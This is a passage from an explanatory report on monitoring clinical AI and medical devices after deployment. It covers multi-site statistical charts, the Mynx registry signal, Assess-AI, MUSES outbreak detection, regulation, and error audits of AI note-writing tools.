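Hospitals also share influences such as winter illness, national guidelines and coding rules. If these create a correlation of only 0.1 between any two of the 20 sites, the variance of their combined result nearly triples, because the shared variation does not average out. A pooled chart designed for independent sites would then give a false alarm roughly once a year instead of once in 19 years. With a threshold that allows for the correlation, the delay in detecting a shift at all 20 sites rises from 8 weeks to 22.

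Comparing sites removes the shared part. If the hospitals know which five to watch, they can chart the difference between those five and the other 15. By the rule of thumb, that chart detects the shift in 37 weeks, compared with 43 weeks for a chart of the five alone.

Such comparisons depend on what happens at the other sites. Mid Staffordshire expected a ratio of about 114 in the 2007 guide and received 127, partly because Dr Foster Intelligence had recalculated the national baseline. A hospital that doesn't improve while others do, as may have happened at Bristol, will also look worse.

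Sites may also adopt a national change at different times. In 2007, new guidance widened the use of the palliative care code. Using this code raises a hospital's expected deaths and so lowers its mortality ratio. By late 2008, five trusts, including Mid Staffordshire, were using it far more than others. Anyone comparing hospitals could have mistaken the change in coding for better care.

If an AI vendor's update makes a system worse at every site at once, a chart that compares sites with each other will not reveal the decline. A pooled chart with a fixed baseline can detect it, but is slow when only a few sites have changed. A health service needs both charts and has to divide its allowance of false alarms between them.

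## A faulty device found through a shared registry, and the rules for AI

Imperial College London can chart deaths at every English trust because all the trusts submit the same kind of record for each admission. American hospitals share a similar record of heart procedures, the CathPCI Registry, and researchers used it to check whether a medical device was harming patients. The device contains no AI, but the case shows how hospitals can pool their records to find a problem too small for any one of them to detect.

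### The Mynx closure device

To open a blocked heart artery, doctors often thread a thin tube up from an artery in the groin. Removing the tube leaves a hole, which the Mynx device seals with a gel that dissolves within 30 days. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Mynx in May 2007. Doctors were using it about 70,000 times a year, according to Fox News' *Database analysis confirms more complications with artery sealing device*.

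Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, compared 73,124 patients who received a Mynx closure device between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices. The main outcome was any vascular complication before discharge, such as bleeding at the puncture site that needed treatment. About 1,800 hospitals supplied data, and VUMC News' *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017) gives complication rates of 1.21% with the Mynx and 0.76% with the other devices. The relative risk was 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78).

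Few doctors could have noticed a difference that small. In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues later analysed 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres over 51 months, an average of about 17 per centre per year. A centre of that size would see a complication roughly once every five years with the Mynx and once every eight years with the other devices.

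### Matching patients and testing every quarter

Doctors may choose different devices for different kinds of patient, so the researchers' software, called DELTA, first matched the patients. It estimated a propensity score for each one, which is the probability that a doctor would choose the Mynx for someone with those characteristics:

propensity score = P(Mynx | age, sex, diabetes, kidney function, …)

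The model used 15 characteristics. DELTA then paired each Mynx patient with someone who received a different device within six months of the same date and whose score was within 0.01. Two paired patients may differ in age or in whether they have diabetes, but across thousands of pairs these differences largely balance out. DELTA redid the matching every quarter, when new data arrived.

After each matching, it compared the complication rates for all the patients so far and signalled if the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Eleven such tests at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm about one time in five. DELTA therefore widened the intervals with an adapted O'Brien–Fleming method, which demands very strong evidence at first and less at each later test. In the method's standard form, the difference at test k out of 11 has to exceed this many standard errors:

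threshold ≈ 2.1 × √(11 / k)

The table compares that threshold with the difference one would expect if patients had arrived at a steady rate.

| Test | Months of data | Standard errors needed | Standard errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 33 | 2.1 | 8.7 |

By this calculation the signal should have come at the third test, and it did.

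The method requires fixing the number of tests in advance, so it suits a study with an end date. A hospital has to monitor an AI system for as long as it is in use, and a CUSUM is better for that.

Nine months is quick, but the Mynx had been on sale for more than three years before this surveillance began. When Majithia and colleagues added patients from July 2009 onwards, the signal came a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2010. In that year, doctors used the device on another 24,949 patients in the registry. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the earlier signal might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That figure appears to count every complication after the signal. About 0.73% of those patients would have had a complication with another device, compared with 1.20% with the Mynx, so the number avoided would have been nearer to 400.

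### What voluntary reports could and could not show

The FDA relies heavily on hospitals, doctors, patients and manufacturers to report individual injuries. Between 1996 and 2000 it received nearly 2,000 reports of serious events involving closure devices and 36 reports of deaths, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Postmarket surveillance of vascular closure devices*. These reports could not show whether one device was worse than another, because nobody reports the patients who do well and a widely used device generates more reports than a rarely used one. The FDA therefore worked with the American College of Cardiology to analyze the college's registry data, and the analysis linked one of the devices to a higher complication rate.

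Reports were still useful for deciding what to test, just as staff remarks can help hospitals decide which sites to watch. Resnic's team chose the Mynx because earlier reports had suggested it might cause complications, and they set their protocol before examining the study data. They could therefore use a less strict threshold than if they had searched every device for every possible harm.

Matching cannot correct for anything the registry did not record, such as exactly where the doctor punctured the artery. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) quotes an editorial suggesting that doctors may have reserved the Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, and noting that doctors need practice with these devices. The higher risk appeared again in 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015, and other closure devices produced no similar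 signal. The repeat finding makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but any bias in who received the Mynx could have affected both groups of patients.

### What the regulator and the maker did

Resnic said the FDA was looking into the device, but its complication rates were still within the range seen before approval. By that standard, the Mynx was performing as expected, even though it was doing worse than competing devices. Cardinal Health, which made the Mynx at the time, replied that it had data supporting the device's safety and stood behind its products. The editorial recommended that the FDA warn doctors.

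The Mynx was still on sale after the study came out. In June 2024 the FDA approved a new version for closing veins, the *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*. Another study, *Femoral Artery Closure Devices vs Manual Compression During Cardiac Catheterization*, also found a higher risk of haematoma (a collection of blood under the skin) with the Mynx than with two competitors.

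The decision was slow even though the signal came quickly, partly because nobody had agreed how much extra risk would justify acting. Majithia and colleagues recommend setting that level in advance and acting on weaker evidence when the possible harm is death.

### What a registry for AI would need

DELTA depended on four kinds of information, and hospitals often lack the equivalent for AI.

| What DELTA had | What clinical AI would need |
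|---|---|
| The device used in each patient | The product, version, threshold and any local training, recorded with every output |
| One definition of a complication | One definition of each outcome, such as sepsis |
| A record of procedures that went well | A log of every patient the system assessed, including those it did not flag |
| Similar patients who had other devices | Patients assessed without the system, or with another product or version |

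Michael Matheny, who developed DELTA with Resnic, told VUMC News that a maker may start altering a device within two or three years of launch. If the evidence arrives late, the maker can argue that it no longer applies. AI vendors can update their products much more often, sometimes without explaining what has changed, as with the note-writing tool in San Francisco. DELTA grouped devices that worked the same way into families to get larger samples. A registry could group AI versions too, but a fault in one version would then be harder to see.

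Even the same version can behave differently at each hospital, as Epic's second sepsis model did after local training. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* proposes that each hospital keep a profile of every AI model, with its accuracy split by scanner, scanning protocol and threshold, among other things. If hospitals submit scores as well as alerts, a registry can also compare AUC and calibration, which do not depend on the threshold. When a hospital has retrained a model on its own patients, though, the fairest comparison may be with that model's past performance.

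A comparison group is the hardest to arrange, because a hospital usually switches an AI system on for everyone. One becomes possible when a vendor updates its customers' systems in stages. Suppose it updates ten of 20 hospitals first, each hospital produces 50 alerts a month, and the update lowers the share of correct alerts from 20% to 16%. After three months, the two groups would differ by nearly three standard errors, provided the hospitals were otherwise alike. If the vendor updates all 20 on the same night, the hospitals can only compare results from before and after the update, and anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference.

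### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry for AI that reads scans, in November 2024. It covers 12 uses, including detecting brain haemorrhage and collapsed lung and assessing bone age, according to the College's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026).

Each site submits the AI's results, details of the scan and the radiologist's report, with identifying details removed. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a haemorrhage. The registry calculates how often that answer agrees with the AI's result, and compares the site with others. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), written by staff at the college and a colleague, describes how sites can split these figures by scanner and software version, and open the scans on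 which the AI and the radiologist disagreed.

The radiologist's report is only a substitute for the true diagnosis, and the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing it. The rate of agreement can also fall only slightly when the AI starts missing many more haemorrhages. Suppose 5% of scans show a haemorrhage, and the AI detects 90% of these and correctly clears 95% of the other scans. If every report is right, the AI and the reports agree on 94.75% of scans. If the AI's detection rate then falls to 70%, it misses three times as many haemorrhages, but agreement falls only to 93.75%.

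Misread reports can also make an AI look worse than it is. If the language model mistook 1% of the normal reports for haemorrhages, the AI in this example would seem to detect 76% of haemorrhages instead of 90%. Changing the language model could therefore make the AI seem to decay at every site at once. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* acknowledge that language models make mistakes and say that the college tests its prompts and monitors the results.

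Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the Assess-AI registry and dozens more were preparing to join. It also reported 22 health systems and 965 facilities in ARCH-AI, a separate scheme that recognises good AI governance. None of these publications describes a real case of decay found through Assess-AI. Coombs and colleagues illustrate its use with a hypothetical scanner upgrade.

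### Other shared monitoring

Two NHS trusts have tried a different design, in which X-rays stay at each hospital and only summary results leave. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial AI products on past chest X-rays to simulate live use. They used CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, to test whether the odds of the AI reporting each abnormality had doubled or halved.

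The researchers found little drift. Each abnormality had its own chart, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a few signals could occur by chance. The software also flagged some unusual images, mostly because of poor image quality, but the researchers had set its threshold so that just under a tenth of the images it was checking would exceed it.

These results come from only one of the trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the other trust's data after that. A hospital that wants to investigate slow change has to keep its data for much longer.

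The study also asked four staff at each trust to accept or reject the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over three months. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues suggest that staff there were starting to rely on the AI too much, but the staff may just have become used to how the products present their findings. The study did not measure whether the staff or the AI were right. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The trial shows that hospitals can install such a service, but not that it would detect a decline in an AI's performance.

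Larger projects have started more recently. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026) describes a consortium, formed in August 2026, that plans to develop shared methods for evaluating diagnostic AI. Its members treat nearly 20 million patients a year. In 2024, the US health research agency ARPA-H announced PRECISE-AI, a programme that funds research on tools that detect when a clinical AI system has lost accuracy, identify the cause and correct it. The programme does not provide a monitoring service for hospitals.

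### Who has to monitor what

The rules on post-market surveillance apply mainly to manufacturers. Hospitals mostly have voluntary standards, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists several of them. The table summarises what applies to medical devices, including AI that qualifies as one.

| | Makers | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and do further studies if the FDA orders them | Must report deaths and serious injuries |
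| European Union | Must collect data on devices in use, and report serious incidents and significant rises in lesser ones | National rules on reporting; AI Act duties postponed |
| Great Britain | Must collect data on devices in use, look for trends and report serious incidents | No duty under the 2025 surveillance rules |

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed that December, and the request proposed no new duties. The FDA can require a study of a particular product, but *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that continuous monitoring in radiology is not compulsory. Professional bodies are trying to fill the gap. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility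 AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology will start accrediting facilities for their use of AI, with ten pilot sites in early 2027. The assessment will include continuous monitoring.

The FDA has also made some updates easier. When a maker applies for approval, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. A plan for a mammography AI could allow new thresholds after a scanner upgrade. This would speed up the repair, but someone would still have to notice the problem.

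The EU's AI Act goes further than the EU's device rules. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Another article requires hospitals to monitor these systems according to the instructions and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in medical devices. The rules for devices may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving devices out of the part of the Act that imposes these duties directly.

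Great Britain's surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They give makers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, down from 30.

Rules about incidents are poorly suited to slow decay. If a model gradually starts to overstate everyone's risk, people may never recognise any single event as an incident, so a maker that counts incidents would see no trend.

US device law excludes software that makes recommendations to doctors if it does not analyse images or signals and the doctor can check the reasons for each recommendation. The amiodarone reminder in Boston would meet these conditions, but an image reader does not. Risk scores are harder to classify because a doctor may not be able to see how the model reached its estimate.

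Note-writing tools are the most common kind of AI in the US hospital survey, and also among the least regulated. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), by researchers at Duke University, states that many documentation tools are outside the FDA's authority, and even outside any federal regulation. England is stricter. According to NHS guidance from 2025, tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices.

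### Whether monitoring should be compulsory

The registry that exposed the Mynx problem covers about 90% of US procedures that open heart arteries. A voluntary AI registry is likely to start with large, well-funded health systems, although small hospitals have the most to gain from pooling data. Each hospital also has a reason to let others do the work, because finding a fault at one site benefits every customer of the same vendor.

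Cost is an obvious objection. Assess-AI costs $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus a $500 registration fee for organisations new to the college's registries. Staff time may cost more than these fees, since someone has to connect the systems and review the disagreements. A hospital that cannot afford this might give up an AI tool that was helping its patients. Joyce and colleagues fear an "AI divide" and want technical support for poorer health systems.

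Responsibility is also unclear. A vendor knows when it changed the software but may never learn what happened to the patients, while the hospital that has those outcomes may not know which version it was running. The hospital's licence may also forbid it to correct the model. Reporting a problem could expose a hospital to legal claims, so Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting those who share safety information.

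These objections are strong reasons not to make every small hospital run its own statistical tests, but weaker reasons not to require good records. Vendors could attach a version number to every output, hospitals could keep the outputs and outcomes, and a shared registry could do the analysis, as the cardiologists' registry did for the Mynx. Collecting outcomes would still be the main expense, particularly for conditions such as sepsis that hospitals define differently. The registry would also miss any harms its designers had not thought to include.

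## New York emergency departments: finding events that have no category yet

A registry can count only the harms its designers defined in advance, and health departments have the same problem when they watch for outbreaks. In many places, hospitals send them the complaint a triage nurse types for each emergency patient. Software sorts the complaints under fixed headings, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and flags any heading with more visits than usual. This works well for flu, but the software may mix an unfamiliar illness in with common complaints or split it between several headings, so that nobody knows about it until a clinician points it out.

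Researchers in New York tested a program that forms its own categories from the text. It looks for public-health events rather than faults in AI systems, but a hospital looking for a fault nobody anticipated has much the same problem.

### The pentamidine requests

In 1981 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, was the country's only supplier of pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia. The patients were normally children with immune deficiencies or adults whose illness or treatment had weakened their immune system. Sandy Ford, a technician at the CDC, handled doctors' requests for the drug. *In Memoriam* (2016), her obituary in a CDC journal, says she noticed early in 1981 that more requests were for adult men. One New York doctor wanted a second course for a patient who had not responded to the first, which had never happened before. Two weeks later another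 doctor told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford told her supervisor. On 5 June the CDC published the first report of what became known as AIDS, based on five patients whom doctors in Los Angeles had noticed independently.

The CDC's records could have shown the change sooner. According to *Epidemiologic Aspects of the Current Outbreak of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections* (1982), the agency received one doubtful request for an adult with no underlying illness between January 1976 and June 1980. It received nine in the second half of 1980 and had filled 42 by late 1981. At the earlier rate, two or more requests in six months would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a chart of requests for these patients would probably have flagged the increase in 1980.

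Nobody kept such a chart, because nobody had a reason to count these patients separately. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, write that the CDC's task force had to start by defining a case. They also report that when the first few cases appeared in a group of 7,000 gay men in San Francisco, 30% of the men were already infected. Ford noticed the pattern before any monitoring system detected it, but the epidemic was already large by then.

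### Letting the text form its own headings

In *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022) tested their program, MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan), on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. MUSES first corrects common spelling errors. Neill's *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* lists dozens of spelling variants of "vomiting" that each occur more than 15 times.

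The program then works in three steps:

1. It learns what is ordinary. A topic model finds words that tend to occur together in past complaints, such as "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". MUSES learns 25 of these static topics and keeps them fixed.
2. It lets new topics form. The program fits another 25 topics to the last three hours of complaints, making them as different as possible from the static ones. Unfamiliar words, and familiar words in new combinations, tend to end up in these emerging topics. Each complaint then goes to its most probable topic.
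3. It searches for clusters. For each emerging topic, the program counts complaints in every combination of time window (one to three hours), hospital (one, or all together), age range and sex.

It compares each count with the number expected from the previous 28 days:

score = C × ln(C / B) + B − C

C is the count and B is the expected number. The score is zero unless C exceeds B. Like the scores in Wald's test, it measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the usual rate does.

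On 28 November 2014, for example, nine people arrived at one hospital within 17 minutes after drinking tainted coffee. If 0.1 such complaints were expected, the score would be 31.6. Under a broad heading with 20 expected visits, the same nine patients would raise the count to 29, and the score would be only 1.8.

A search through so many combinations will always find some high scores by chance. The program accounts for this by checking how high the top score tends to be in randomly generated data with no real clusters.

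### What the health department made of the results

New York has no complete list of unusual events to check MUSES against, so the researchers asked staff at the city's health department to judge its findings. They compared MUSES with a program that uses the same score to look for single words that have become more common. They shuffled the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each program into one list, so the staff did not know which program had found each one.

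| | MUSES | Single-word program |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters in the top 500 | 320 | 246 |
| Clusters reported to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| False positives among those | 59 | 125 |
| Highly relevant clusters in the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

A meaningful cluster was a group of cases that were truly related, and a highly relevant one might be worth investigating, such as several cases of bacterial meningitis. Only about one in eight of MUSES's top 200 clusters was highly relevant. Another 102 were meaningful but of no interest to the department, including 28 groups of people hurt in motor vehicle accidents. The workload would still be light, since 200 clusters in six years is about one every 11 days.

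The comparison can't show how many events both programs missed. The researchers also drew the static topics from a sample of all six years, so the program had already learned from text written after many of the events it was meant to find. A live system would not have that text, and it is hard to say whether having it helped or hurt the results.

In two episodes, people noticed a new pattern first. One followed Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. The storm had closed clinics, so more complaints mentioned "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen". Health-department staff saw the increase when they read the complaints, and they created a new category for patients who needed medication. MUSES later found similar clusters in the same data without being given such a category.

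The other episode was COVID-19. The researchers ran MUSES on records from March to June 2020, and at least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to the disease. But the earliest of the 33 dates from 17 March, 16 days after the city confirmed its first case. A lower threshold might have produced earlier signals, but also more false ones. Because cough and fever are such common complaints, MUSES may also have assigned the first cases to its static topics.

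### Telling the program what to ignore

The researchers then let users mark each cluster as a topic to monitor or ignore, and MUSES adds that topic to its fixed ones. It searches the monitored topics directly, while complaints that match an ignored topic mostly drop out of the search.

To test this, health-department staff reviewed nine months of records from 2016, again without knowing which version had found each cluster. They judged each day's top five clusters from a version that never changed and from one that the researchers updated every two weeks with the staff's feedback. The updated version found 49 highly relevant clusters, and the unchanged version found 32. Three of the updated version's clusters resembled something the staff had already chosen to ignore, compared with 78 of the unchanged version's.

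Much of the gain from feedback was in familiar problems. Eighteen of the 49 clusters came from monitored topics such as smoke inhalation and carbon monoxide. The other 31 came from emerging topics, about the same as the 32 found without feedback. There is some evidence that feedback also helped with unfamiliar events, because the updated version found 24 kinds of event and the unchanged one found 18. Even so, staff reviewing five clusters a day would have looked at about 27 for each highly relevant one.

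Ignoring a topic is also risky. For example, if a hospital tells the program to ignore nurses' frequent complaints about too many alerts, the program could miss a real surge in alerts like the one at Michigan in 2020.

### Two reports at each of five hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals use the same AI sepsis score and send staff reports to a shared database. In one month, two nurses at each of five hospitals write that the score "goes blank after transfer". Similar wording normally turns up once a month across all 20 hospitals, or 0.05 times per hospital. The formula gives these scores:

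| What the program counts | Reports | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase at one affected hospital | 2 | 0.05 | 5.4 |
| The phrase at all 20 hospitals | 10 | 1 | 14.0 |
| The phrase at the five affected hospitals | 10 | 0.25 | 27.1 |
| Every report headed "software problem", all 20 hospitals | 110 | 100 | 0.5 |

The fixed heading shows nothing, because ten extra reports are well within its normal variation.

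The chance of two reports at one hospital in any month is about 1 in 800. But a program that tracks 25 equally rare topics at 20 hospitals makes 500 such comparisons a month and would find a pair like this in nearly half of all months, so no single hospital has good grounds to act.

Across all 20 hospitals, ten reports on any one of the 25 topics would occur by chance about once in 30,000 years. The program could signal at six reports instead and give a false alarm only about once in five or six years. Six reports could come from just three hospitals.

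In the earlier example, where five of 20 sites had shifted, the other 15 added so much noise that pooling was slow. Here the other 15 add very little noise because their staff almost never use the phrase. Searching every possible set of five hospitals would therefore help only slightly. It raises the score by 13.1 points, but correcting for the 15,504 possible sets subtracts about 9.6, leaving a gain of about 3.5.

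The result depends heavily on wording. If staff at the five hospitals wrote "blank", "no score", "resets", "just dashes" and "vanished", the program might form five topics with two reports each. If each topic was normally as rare as the original phrase, each would score only 0.4 across the 20 hospitals. The score could also be too high if a bulletin about the fault led nurses everywhere to adopt its wording.

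### Why reports about AI are harder to use

Nobles and colleagues did not test MUSES on reports about software, so its value for finding AI faults is speculative. The most obvious obstacle is having too few reports. New York's emergency departments produced roughly 1,600 complaints in an average three hours, because every patient has one. Staff reports exist only when someone takes the trouble to write them. The feedback faces at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt brought in about 60 comments a month combined, far too few to learn 25 topics from. Override comments are much more plentiful, but they exist only where there is an alert.

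A three-hour window is also poorly suited to detecting a slow fault. A hospital could use a window of several months, but Nobles and colleagues recommend relearning the static topics every few months to keep up with changes in patients and record-keeping. Relearning could make a slow fault part of what counts as ordinary, so the hospital would have to keep at least one set of topics from a fixed period.

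MUSES examines either one hospital or all of them, so it cannot single out a group of five. *Spatial Semantic Scan* (2015) describes a related method that learns the topic and the affected places together. That method favours places close to each other, which suits an infection or a gas leak. An AI fault is more likely to affect hospitals that share a software version or a type of scanner. If each report recorded those details, a program could search a few dozen sensible groups instead of thousands of arbitrary ones.

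Some false alarms for a health department would be useful to a hospital. Nobles and colleagues warn that an upgrade to a hospital's record system can create a meaningless cluster, but someone monitoring an AI tool that reads those records may need to know about the upgrade.

The privacy problem is harder to solve. An odd phrase from a small hospital can identify a patient, which a monthly count usually can't. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy as one reason so little clinical text is available for training and testing these programs. Hospitals could keep the text and share only the number of reports on each topic, but they would first have to agree on the topics, which wouldn't include one for a new fault.

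### Language models and live tests

A language model can help when wording varies, because it can match phrases with similar meanings, such as "goes blank" and "no score". Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, used one, BERT, to look for unusual illness in GPs' notes. Their system, ERNIE, turns each consultation into a list of numbers, then compresses the list and tries to rebuild it. The rebuilt list is less accurate for unusual consultations than for ordinary ones. ERNIE then groups similar unusual consultations and lists their key words.

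The researchers trained ERNIE on records from the northern Netherlands. In January and February 2020, before the country's first confirmed COVID-19 case, it found a cluster of eight consultations that mentioned a metallic taste, cough and headache. It also found 31 other clusters in those months, and nobody at the time would have known which one mattered. When the researchers added 30 invented cases of West Nile virus, ERNIE flagged 29 and put 27 of them in one cluster. It found no clusters in July 2022, when there was no known outbreak, though one month is little evidence of its usual false alarm rate. ERNIE also found clusters of respiratory illness in young children in two other Dutch regions during a known surge, so it worked there despite differences in local wording.

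Other recent systems look for something already defined. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) uses a language model to find self-harm and reports that the method transferred between hospitals, although some hospitals may need a different threshold. University of Maryland's *AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments* describes a similar search for patients who had been near infected animals. The model sometimes flagged patients who had only been near a dog, so a person has to check the results.

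The New York study and all three language-model studies used past records. In a 2022 Marketplace interview, *A new machine learning model could help public health officials get ahead*, Daniel Neill, who helped develop MUSES, said he hoped health departments would use it daily. For now, people do this work by reading. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* explains that clinicians go through national incident records to find "new or under-recognised issues". The UK government has announced a trial of an AI warning system that would analyse hospital data and staff reports together.

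New York's health department has run a live search without preset categories, using diagnosis codes instead of free text and no language model. The codes form a tree, from broad groups of diseases down to specific ones, and the software looks for an unusual rise on any branch. *Asyndromic Surveillance of New York City Emergency Department Diagnoses* reports on daily runs from April to August 2025. The department contacted dialysis networks because of a rise in admissions for acute kidney failure during extreme heat in June, and child care programmes because of a long-lasting rise in hand, foot and mouth disease. On past data, the method would have signalled a rise in viral pneumonia on 13 March 2020, two days before officials announced that COVID-19 was spreading widely in the community. Codes avoid the problem of local wording, and the department already receives them for every visit. But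 they describe the patient's condition, so this kind of search could find an AI fault only after it had made enough people ill in the same way.

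## AI note-writing tools: monitoring text when the product keeps changing

The New York program searched for unusual wording in text that people had typed, whereas AI note-writing tools, or AI scribes, generate the text themselves. A hospital must check whether the drafts are getting worse while the vendor may be changing the model that writes them.

### From the conversation to the signed note

A scribe first uses speech recognition to turn the recording into a transcript and label who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note with sections such as history, examination and plan. The clinician edits and signs the note.

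Errors can enter during speech recognition or when the language model writes the note. In *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, the vendor Abridge's own account, Oberst, Liang and Lipton report that its speech recognition had a word error rate of 12.7% on one internal test but captured 97.0% of medical terms. The language model can then leave out a symptom or record a planned test as already done. AI scribes also copy other people's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), one product carried 11 of 20 planted interpreter errors into the note, and another carried 12.

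There is no single correct note to compare a draft with, because two doctors would write different notes about the same visit and both might be acceptable. Even clinicians' notes are a poor reference standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

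The product can also change without a new name. Abridge says it uses several models together so that clinicians never have to think about which one is behind their tools. Abridge's *Innovation at the speed of trust* describes new specialty-specific models added to the existing product in December 2025. The company says it tests upgrades in blinded comparisons and releases them in stages, but a hospital may not know when its own drafts changed.

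Clinicians mostly correct errors without telling anyone. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 consultations at the University of California, San Francisco, only 467 of which received written comments. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 comments. Many comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often.

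### What slow decay would look like

Suppose doctors give advice about when to seek emergency care in 40% of consultations, and the AI's draft note omits it in 5% of those. If the omission rate rises to 10% over a year, the share of all notes with this omission goes from 2% to 4%. A doctor with 80 consultations a week would go from about three omissions a fortnight to about three a week, in notes that read as smoothly as before.

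A vendor's update could make an AI scribe less accurate, but accuracy can also decline while the model stays the same. For example, users told Abridge about names of newly marketed drugs that were new to its models. If doctors prescribe such drugs more each month, misspellings will increase gradually, starting in the specialties that adopt the drugs first.

### How many drafts contain errors

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit so far. The team ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. The team then had the same model and one from another company each try to refute all 5,898, with a third model to settle disagreements, which left 618 confirmed errors. At least one confirmed error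 appeared in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. Two products also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which made some errors more likely. If invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, the figure falls to 24.8%.

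In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes, usually within hours of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. The three-product audit found a similar figure for omissions, 15.4%, but the methods were so different that the match may be a coincidence.

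Neither study shows whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes contained invented content.

Error rates also depend on the consultations. In the three-product audit, the rate was 43.4% for UK primary care recordings and 13.5% for one set of scripted scenarios. A change in a clinic's patients could therefore change its error rate.

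No published study appears to follow one scribe's error rate through successive versions. The San Francisco test of a monitor that bets on doctors' edits came closest, but it covered one department and one update, and it measured edits instead of errors. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they studied. Multi-site studies have mostly measured time. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) describes one at five US academic institutions, where scribes saved about 13 to 16 minutes per eight-hour session. The study did not assess note quality.

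### AI judges and what they miss

Clinicians can't check every draft, since one vendor's system alone writes notes for more than a million consultations a week. Vendors therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this approach, drawing partly on both papers by Fox and colleagues.

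Judges are poor at noticing what is missing from a note. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. They tested eight judge designs, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

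In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note. The most sensitive design flagged 42% of notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of intact notes. The researchers think omissions are hard to detect because a judge can look up a statement in the transcript, but has no statement to look up when something is missing.

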